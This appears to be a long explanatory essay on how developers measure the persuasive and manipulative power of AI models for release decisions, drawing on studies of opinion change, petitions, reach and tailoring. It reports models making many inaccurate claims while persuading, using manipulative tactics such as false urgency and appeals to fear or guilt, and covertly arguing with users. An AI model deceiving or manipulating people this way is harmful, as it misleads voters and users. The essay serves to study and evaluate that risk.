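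In these short political conversations, no method of tailoring the argument to the listener added more than a point to its persuasive effect, although OpenAI had listed personalisation among the factors that make real-world risk hard to judge.

Facts, or at least claims that sounded like facts, made the model more persuasive. The most effective of eight instructions was to argue with facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as presenting an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both this study and one by Lin and colleagues, reports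 that Lin's model became much less persuasive when the researchers told it to use no factual claims.

The claims were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under a different instruction. But a Llama model told to make up its evidence became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand of MIT, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model instructed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones.

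Counting the claims a model makes might give developers a quick proxy for its persuasiveness. Across all the conditions that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among the models with developers' own post-training. No detector of manipulative language has accounted for nearly as much. Before developers could rely on the count, it would have to predict results for models outside the experiment. It would also stop working if a developer trained its models to make fewer claims without making them less persuasive.

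How persuasive an AI is depends on the model, the instructions, the format and any extra software that a user adds, so a test for a capability threshold has to specify all of them.

### Comparisons with human persuaders

A score of 10 points is hard to interpret by itself. OpenAI's 2023 scale therefore compared models with human persuaders, and many studies have since done the same. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that directly compared models with human persuaders and found practically no difference. It reports the result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The estimate was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.3.

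Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported a very different result in June 2026. They used newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and much stronger human opponents. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with a model or a person, while the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject. Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, and roughly the top tenth of 1,154 tournament entrants moved it by 7.2. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points. These debaters had chosen the questions, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. The models moved opinion by about 13 points.

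The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved to 9.7 points, though the gain could have been due to chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. A meta-analysis averages results across whatever models and formats earlier researchers happened to use, and this one did not rule out real differences in particular settings. Release decisions concern new models, for which such an average is a poor guide.

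The models led because they wrote more and faster. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A model that a con artist uses to pass for a human on a messaging app would have to stay within the same limits, but a chatbot openly presented as an AI would not. Developers should therefore test a model with these limits to assess the risk of fraud, and without them to assess the risk from political chatbots.

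On OpenAI's old scale, these results would probably put models above Medium, although beating champion debaters in a text chat does not show that they reached High. The AI's effect was about 13 points in the first study and about 14 in the second, which gives some reassurance that the result is repeatable. But the same team ran both studies on the same platform with the same questions.

### How many participants it takes to tell models apart

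It takes few participants to show that a model can persuade people at all. A threshold also has to separate models from one another, and that can take thousands. If σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ the difference that the developer wants to detect, the number of people needed for each model is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so two equally persuasive models will appear different in one experiment out of twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of δ if it exists. With a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale, the formula becomes n = 9,800 / δ².

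| Difference between two models | People needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 |
| 3.5 points (the two versions of GPT-4o) | 800 |
| 2 points | 2,450 |
| 1 point | 9,800 |

Halving the difference that an experiment must detect quadruples the number of participants it needs. Detecting the gain in persuasiveness that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues expect from a tenfold increase in computing power would require nearly 4,000 people per model.

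Collecting a rating before the conversation reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can then remove much of the variation between people. If the first and final ratings have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 882 people per model instead of 2,450, or 36% as many.

Developers can afford even the larger samples, so one that cannot tell its new model from its old one has usually chosen too small a sample. At £12 an hour, the rate that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid their ordinary persuaders, 15 minutes of a participant's time costs £3. An experiment with 4,900 participants would then cost just under £15,000 before the recruitment platform's fees, a trivial sum for a company that trains leading models. Time is not a great obstacle either, since the 2025 study, with 77,000 participants,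 took little more than five months.

### Google's manipulation test

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how a developer has used such an experiment in a release decision. Google recruited 610 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. In one group, 421 people talked to a model that Google had instructed to win them over to a position. Google also gave the model a set of manipulative techniques, which it was allowed but not required to use. The 189 people in the control group read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google measured changes in opinion and whether participants were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause. The test grew out of a wider programme of manipulation studies, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes.

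Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the flashcards on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models and reported that the results did not come near its alert thresholds. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the capability threshold for harmful manipulation and judged the model acceptable for release.

Google's finding of no significant difference means only that chance could explain whatever difference the experiment found. Small experiments often produce this result even when a real difference exists. If 421 people talked to each of the two models and the standard deviation was 25 points, the experiment had only about a 53% chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 points, the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. If the 421 people were instead split between the two models, the chance was about 30%. These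 figures are only a rough guide, because Google analysed its results as odds ratios.

With 421 people per model, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. If the new model came out 1 point ahead, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −2.4 to 4.4 points. The models might be equally persuasive, or the new one might be over 4 points more persuasive.

To show that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one, the developer has to decide in advance how large an increase it would tolerate, and then show that the upper end of the confidence interval lies below that limit. If the tolerance is 2 points and the two models are equally dangerous, an experiment would need about 1,930 people per model for an 80% chance of showing this, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. A small, noisy experiment makes release less likely under this rule, but more likely when the developer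 only looks for a significant difference, because a real increase is easier to miss.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss gradual gains. If five successive models each gain 2 points, the total gain is 10 points, but an experiment with 421 people per model would detect each 2-point gain only about one time in five. Google's flashcards protect against this if they stay the same, because every model is then compared with the same baseline.

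Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but saw no evidence that this made it more effective. An experiment of this size could easily have missed a modest gain in effectiveness.

For the release decision, the model's distance from the alert threshold matters more than how it compares with the old model. Google did not publish the threshold's value with the results, so outsiders cannot tell how far below it the model was, or whether the experiment's uncertainty was small compared with that distance.

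Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives a figure for the effect but again none for the threshold. The highest odds ratio on the belief measures was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. If 20% of flashcard readers changed their minds, their odds would be 0.25. With an odds ratio of 3.6, the odds for people who talked to the model would be 0.9, so about 47% of them changed their minds. If only 5% of flashcard readers changed their minds, the same ratio would imply about 16% for the model. Without the percentages, nobody can tell how many people the model persuaded. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticized Google for publishing only a quick summary of its safety tests.

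Google repeated the human studies for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. The model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), reports that the model had some ability to influence beliefs and behaviour in one-on-one conversations, but that its overall efficacy was below the alert threshold. The card gives neither an effect size nor the threshold. In October, Google devoted about fourteen pages of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) to harmful manipulation, including sections on how it elicited the model's abilities and on independent outside tests. The Gemini 3 Pro report covers harmful manipulation in about three pages.

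A developer sometimes relies on an earlier model's results instead of running a new experiment. Google did this for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, using the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash, using those for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Both times it reasoned that the newer model had no meaningful new capabilities relevant to its safety framework. That assumption may be safe for skills that improve along with general ability, but it is riskier for persuasion, because the two versions of GPT-4o differed so much after a change in post-training alone.

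### What the setting of an experiment distorts

Most participants in these experiments take online studies for money, and they may differ from the public in how much they read, how much they trust a chatbot and how firmly they hold their views. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair but doesn't correct for any such differences from the public. These differences matter less when comparing two models than when estimating how far a model would move an electorate, since a model that argues better with one set of people will often argue better with another. Whether that holds across countries and topics needs to be tested separately.

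Participants who quit can also distort the result. If a pushy model annoys some people into leaving, those who stay will make it look more persuasive than it was. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and there were some signs that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that none of the dropouts had changed their minds, and the main results held.

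Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and oblige them. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. But the bias could go either way, because people who expect persuasion may be more guarded. Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz provides the best evidence against politeness as the explanation, since anyone who accepted a wrong answer to please the researchers gave up money. Politeness should mostly cancel out when a study compares two models, because it affects both groups, but not when the control group reads flashcards, because people may feel more need to be polite after arguing with a chatbot than after reading cards. This would inflate the model's score and make a developer too cautious.

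Participants in these experiments also give the chatbot a level of attention that a campaigner could rarely count on. In the 2025 study, they could have left after two exchanges and still received their full fee, but on average they stayed for seven. That suggests real interest, though they had still come to take part in a study. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results, because it is unclear how many people would voluntarily have a long, fact-filled argument with a chatbot. If a model moves everyone it talks to by 10 points but only one voter in fifty talks to it, average opinion shifts by 0.2 points.

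This objection weakens a forecast more than a capability test. A developer that tests whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen also gives the novice time, access and a reason to try, and treats the likelihood of such an attempt as a separate part of the threat model. A persuasion experiment can similarly measure how a model affects people once they are listening. To judge whether a measured shift in opinion could lead to severe harm, the developer still needs an estimate of the audience, which no experiment of this design provides.

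All these distortions could make a model look more persuasive than it would be in practice. Weak elicitation, a failure to get the best performance out of the model, makes it look less persuasive. Google acknowledged in August that its test environments may not bring out everything a model can do. In its Gemini 3 Pro experiment, Google offered the model manipulative techniques, although Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found that plain information worked better than several psychological strategies. A model instructed to present as much evidence as possible might have scored higher. That approach fits the word "manipulation" less well, but the distinction would not matter to a malicious user.

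The same researchers used their data to estimate the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, personalisation and training. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and nearly 30% of the model's claims were inaccurate. If the limit for release were 12 points, a developer would release the model if it tested only the average condition, but not if it tested the strongest.

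## Does a change of opinion in a study predict what people do outside it?

A shift of 12 points on an opinion scale harms nobody by itself. Harm comes when people vote, pay or recruit others because of it, and several things have to happen first. The model has to reach someone, who has to pay attention, come round to its view, act on it, and not change back when a friend or a newspaper argues the opposite. A rough formula combines these steps:

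extra actions = people reached × share who engage × increase in the probability of acting × share of the increase that lasts

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to engage, which brings the second factor close to 1, and then ask for their opinions instead of observing their actions. The results track severe harm only if opinions are a good proxy for actions and the other factors don't vary too much.

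### Opinions and actions

Some recent experiments have measured both opinions and behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which a leading model tried to get participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and an email address. Compared with a control group that discussed a neutral subject, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first, they also gave more of their bonus money to the organisation behind the petition, but only by about 8 pence.

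A short conversation can change what people do, at least when the action takes little effort. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that led to the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 versions (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), and the correlation between their effects on opinion and on signing was 0.05. Among the eight persuasive strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, which chance could easily explain. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for an instruction that let the model combine all the strategies.

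One reason may be that the two measures pick up changes in different people. Opinions moved mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A model could therefore greatly help a violent movement by getting existing sympathisers to act, with little change on an opinion scale.

However, the correlations come from few data points. With 15 versions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, and random error in each version's score pulls the estimate towards zero. Five models are also too few to show whether the model that changes opinions most usually gets the most people to act. The two measures did agree in a comparison of very different persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, whose AI had changed opinions more than professional canvassers could, also gave people a £1 bonus and the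 chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

A change of opinion can also overstate the effect on behaviour. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models that argued for the theory substantially increased belief in it, but had little effect on the mock social media posts participants then wrote. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, so the last factor in the formula depends partly on whether people are later corrected.

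A developer can measure simple actions in the same session, as Google does with petitions and donations, instead of using opinions as a proxy. But these actions are much smaller than those involved in severe harm. Signing a petition takes a minute, and nobody can infer from it how many people would hand their savings to a fraudster or abandon the party they have always voted for.

### The price of a persuaded voter

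Getting someone into a conversation can be harder than persuading them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and combines the two in a single figure, the cost per persuaded voter.

Two survey experiments with 10,417 people measured acceptance. In the first, some participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. In the second experiment, which covered three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did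 no better than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

To estimate the cost of advertising, the researchers took a price of $50 per thousand viewings from campaign professionals. They also asked 12 experts how much of the effect in the survey, where people had to watch, would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, which turned the lasting effect of 5 points into 0.05 points:

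$50 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

For chatbots, they assumed that the full 5 points would carry over, and tried several ways of buying conversations.

| How the campaign gets an audience | Cost per viewing or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
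| Chatbot, with paid participants from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the researchers discounted the advertisement's effect by 99% and didn't discount the chatbot's. The median expert's discount would leave 14% of the effect. Applying it to both methods would bring the cost per persuaded voter to about $7 for the advertisement and between $340 and $530 for the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they treated the two differently, and they also found that people on Prolific engaged more readily than people who came through Meta. The framework is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for estimating which method is cheaper.

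Its figures on reach are firmer because they come from actual attempts to find an audience. Meta showed 8,253 people the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, a campaign that reached half of all American adults would gain about 57,000 votes. Chen, Kalla and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods.

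The models have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven newer models changed attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. But better arguments can't persuade people who never open the conversation, and response rates in the 2026 midterm elections were still low. Vector Political, which sells AI texting to campaigns, told NPR in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that it had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 messages.

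### How far effects shrink in real campaigns

A field experiment on campaigning randomly selects which voters a campaign contacts and compares them with the rest, so its result reflects all the steps that a survey skips. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such experiments in the United States and added nine of their own. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact some months before an election can look effective, but the effect disappears by election day, according to a summary in Mother Jones.

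Persuasion can still work in some cases when its average effect is zero. Kalla and Broockman report that the campaign group Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade, then focused on them. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the usual way of choosing targets would have. A model that could identify such voters might do the same at low cost, although simple personalisation has made chatbots little more persuasive in experiments.

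The result may also not apply to other countries. In *Does political campaigning make a difference to election results?*, Pack cites British research that does find an effect of local campaigning. That research compares places where parties campaigned more with places where they campaigned less, measured by spending, for example. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than random assignment because parties tend to spend most where they already expect a close result.

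In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar case about AI. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since polls miss for many reasons and the result may reflect the limits of advertising in general rather than of AI. His evidence on influence operations is better. OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models covered five operations, none of which gained a real audience. The operators had fluent text, which suggests that their difficulty was reaching people.

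### Conversations that people choose

Leaflets and advertisements may be poor comparisons for a chatbot. A voter who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal is already giving it the attention that a campaign has to buy, and the chatbot can answer that voter's own objections for as long as the conversation lasts. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and suggests that AI persuasion works on a different scale. This kind of exposure is also common. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

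The reply holds for leaflets, but Kalla and Broockman's own nine experiments tested personal contact, and their average effect was also zero. A canvasser on the doorstep can listen and respond too, so if the reply succeeds, it must be because the voter chose the conversation.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a question close to this one by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments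 probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an argument.

This is the most direct evidence so far of how much an effect can shrink between a survey and ordinary use, but it concerns only one policy, which users may seldom have raised. The effect could be larger in the week before an election, when many people ask a chatbot how to vote. The 1 point is also an average over the whole group, including anyone who never discussed the policy with the chatbot. So small an effect is hard to establish with 3,160 participants, but if it is real, the same chatbot with 50 million users would change half a million people's answers.

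### Equal scores, unequal harm

Suppose a good test finds that one conversation with either of two models makes people 10 percentage points more likely to take some harmful action. A campaign uses the first model to text voters and gets about the response rate that Vector Political reported. A company builds the second into a popular app, where a fifth of users ask about the subject. Suppose also that in both cases half the effect lasts until people have to act. All the figures for the app are invented.

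| | Texting campaign | Popular app |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| Share who engage | 1% | 20% |
| Increase in the probability of acting | 10 points | 10 points |
| Share of the increase that lasts | 50% | 50% |
| Extra harmful actions | 1,250 | 500,000 |

The second model does 400 times as much harm. If the first were twice as persuasive, a test would rank it as far more dangerous, but it would still cause only 2,500 harmful actions. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research on digital persuasion has focused too much on the effect per person, when the number of people exposed also matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness.

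Reach matters much less when someone wants to talk one person, such as a bank official or a safety engineer, into a single disastrous decision, and the persuader can keep trying. Average effects in elections are weak evidence about that threat, and a test score would be much stronger evidence if it came from a suitable task.

A capability score doesn't account for the audience, but a developer can estimate the audience for its own app reasonably well because it knows how many people use the app and roughly what they ask about. It can then calculate how large an effect would cause a given harm and use that as a threshold. If 100,000 extra votes would decide an election and 10 million users might discuss it with the model, an effect of 1 percentage point on voting would be enough. Detecting a change that small in a yes-or-no action can take about 39,000 people in each group, which is expensive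 but possible for a large company. When other companies build products on the model, or anyone can download it, the developer has to assume an audience, and that assumption could determine whether the same score justifies release or refusal.

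## Does a result for one audience or subject hold for another?

A developer that estimates a model's audience also has to assume that this audience will respond much like the participants in its experiment. Most participants so far have been British or American adults talking about politics, but popular chatbots have users all over the world, and a fraudster would talk about money. If a model's effect varies widely between audiences and topics, its score depends on which ones the developer happened to test.

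### Nine studies on policy, money and health

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. The studies cover three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal from their own country, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between a strong food supplement and a gentler one with fewer side effects.

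Participants gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after one of three treatments. About a third read flip cards whose arguments favoured one side. Another third talked to the model, which had a hidden goal but had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The rest talked to the model after the researchers had told it to pursue its goal with manipulative tactics.

Participants who started on the model's side counted as persuaded if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Those who started on the other side had to cross the midpoint. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also donate part of their bonus, stake it on their investment strategy or give it up for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

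In each cell below, the first figure is for people who talked to the model with manipulative instructions and the second is for those who read the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their initial view | 56% / 47% | 49% / 17% | 59% / 58% |
| Switched sides | 49% / 31% | 65% / 35% | 55% / 46% |
| Signed the petition or asked for advice | 40% / 34% | 20% / 17% | 21% / 20% |
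| Gave up or staked money | 15% / 12% | 62% / 52% | 11% / 10% |

In policy and finance, the model beat the cards on both belief measures by more than chance would easily explain, but in health it did so only on switching sides. Of the six behavioural differences, only those for petitions and for staking money on an investment were statistically significant.

In finance, the odds that a person's view grew stronger were 4.8 times as high with the model as with the cards. That is higher than the 3.6 in Google's model card, so it may have been above the company's unpublished alert threshold.

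The manipulative instructions had a limited effect that varied by subject. A language model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for them and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet none of the four outcomes in the policy studies differed significantly between the two versions. In finance, the manipulative version did better on one measure, strengthening 49% of views compared with 42% for the other version. In health, it did better on both belief measures.

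Some tactics may even backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and attacks on an out-group with more. These are correlations, though, and a model may appeal to guilt because the listener is already resisting. The language model that checked replies for tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be hard. When simulated users replaced people, it found tactics about twice as often, in 64.5% and 22.3% of replies.

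### How much the flip cards explain

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that context matters, so developers should test a model in each high-risk area where people are likely to use it. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, adds that success in one area does not predict success in another.

Compared with the cards, the model was strongest in finance and weakest in health. But among people who talked to the manipulative model, the share whose views grew stronger was highest in health and lowest in finance. The order reverses because the health cards were so effective, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. They suggest that the health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards or the search results on the policy cards. The finance scale may also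 have contributed, since someone who comes to prefer the safe fund may still want to spread the money. The studies did not include a group that read no arguments, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

The model also performed differently in health. Participants rated its knowledge at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.2 in finance and 4.4 in policy, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on medical subjects made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the low health score partly reflects a safeguard, and a malicious user who got round it might have more success.

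Some of the difference between subjects is probably real. The model got more people to switch sides than the cards did, by 30 percentage points in finance, 18 in policy and 9 in health. If the health cards had been as weak as the finance cards, the model's lead in health would have been 20 points, still well short of 30. On the behavioural measures, which are closer to actual harm, chance could explain the differences between subjects.

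All nine studies used the same model, so they cannot show whether a new model that is more persuasive than its predecessor on policy will also be more persuasive on finance. If gains on one subject usually carry over to others, a developer could track persuasiveness on a single subject and check the others occasionally. For a release decision, whether gains carry over may matter more than whether people are easier to persuade about finance than about health.

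### What the comparison of countries shows

The results differed between at least two countries for every outcome and subject. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act afterwards.

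However, these comparisons combine everyone in a country, including people who only read cards. They show that Indians and Britons sign petitions at different rates, but not that the model influences them differently. Suppose 20% of card readers and 30% of the model's listeners sign in one country, compared with 50% and 60% in another. The signing rates differ greatly between the countries, but the model adds 10 points in both. The policies, funds and bonuses also varied between countries.

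A proper comparison would measure the model's lead over the cards in each country and then compare the leads. This takes many more people because the result combines the random error of four groups instead of two. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a developer needs 4,900 people to detect a 2-point effect in one country, but 19,600 to detect a 2-point difference between the effects in two countries. Each of the nine studies had about 1,100 participants in three groups. Each belief measure applied to only about half of them, so a single study could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more on those measures.

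### Evidence that people respond alike

Older research on political persuasion suggests that its effects usually differ little between audiences. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week they showed some participants current campaign advertisements and others an advertisement for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved a candidate's popularity by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the change in voting intentions could have been due to chance. The effects hardly depended on the viewer's party, the state, the sponsor or whether the advertisement attacked an opponent. As a partial exception, Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones.

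The series also shows how small experiments can exaggerate differences. The 59 weekly results on popularity varied little more than chance would produce, but a few were statistically significant by themselves, one strongly positive and the others negative. Anyone who had seen only those few might have looked for reasons why advertisements worked in October and backfired in May.

Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that information moves people of different parties, ages and races in the same direction and by about the same amount. He mainly defends a weak form of this hypothesis, in which no group moves the opposite way, and accepts that the strong form, in which the effects are identical, is sometimes false. He makes an exception for messages that tell people which groups support a policy, because news that Republicans back a bill can attract Republicans and repel Democrats.

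One of Coppock's examples shows why differences between audiences matter for a release threshold. A newspaper article in favour of a flat tax moved Republicans by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.54. Coppock considers these effects similar, and they may be similar enough for a theory of how people reason. On a 100-point scale, though, they come to about 19 and 9 points. If an AI model had written the article and the limit for release were 10 points, the model would pass a test on Democrats and fail one on Republicans.

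Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects of the advertisements on voting intentions have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Variation of that size hardly matters if the limit is 10 points, but it matters a great deal if the model is in an app so popular that a 1-point change could decide an election.

Participants' initial opinions make a larger difference in conversations with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combination had an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. One likely reason is that people who already agree have less room to move. A developer could therefore lower its model's score by recruiting more people who already hold the view the model will argue for.

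Who delivers the argument seems to matter less. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* pooled eight experiments with 6,139 people and found that a shared age, gender or race did not meaningfully increase the effect of a conversation. The conversations were between people, but the result suggests a chatbot would gain little by posing as someone like the listener.

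The two bodies of research are compatible, because Coppock's evidence is mostly about how different groups of Americans respond to the same message, while the DeepMind studies changed the subject, the task and the country. This suggests that testing only on politics is a bigger worry for a developer than the exact mix of ages and political parties among its participants.

### Arguments tailored to the listener

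If different people needed very different arguments, a model that knew its listener should have a large advantage. The evidence for such an advantage is mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's models write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities or moral values. Across seven experiments with 1,788 participants, people often rated the messages that matched their own profile as more effective, although several traits made no difference. In one experiment, more extraverted people were also willing to pay more for an iPhone after reading an advertisement written for extraverts. In the most rigorous of the published comparisons, where each person saw only one version of a message, matching still raised the ratings but had no significant effect on how much people would pay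 or donate.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* likewise found that people rated real political advertisements higher when the advertisements suited their personality. A high rating is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, because persuasiveness grades correlated only weakly with belief change in Shen and colleagues' study.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured the opinions of 900 people who debated social and political questions with GPT-4 or with each other. Some opponents received six facts about the person, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, its advantage was 22%, which could have been due to chance. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence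 interval of 26% to 161% for the 81% figure. On subjects where people held strong opinions, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant.

Hackenburg and colleagues, with far more participants, found that personalisation added only 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. This is the average gain from three methods: giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on personalised conversations, and using a reward model to choose replies that suited the individual. An earlier experiment, reported by the University of Oxford (2024), also found that GPT's best general message was persuasive without targeting.

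The format may explain some of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than it does for a model that can present twenty facts. Tailoring can also make a message less persuasive when the persuader misjudges the person. In two experiments reported in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than general ones. Correctly tailored appeals beat general ones in only one experiment.

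For short political conversations, a test that gives the model no personal data probably underestimates its persuasiveness only slightly. It is less clear how persuasive a model could be if it drew on months of private conversations, which an assistant may have stored. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation, so its finding that models and humans are about equally persuasive is weak evidence about a model that knows its listener well.

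### A vulnerable minority

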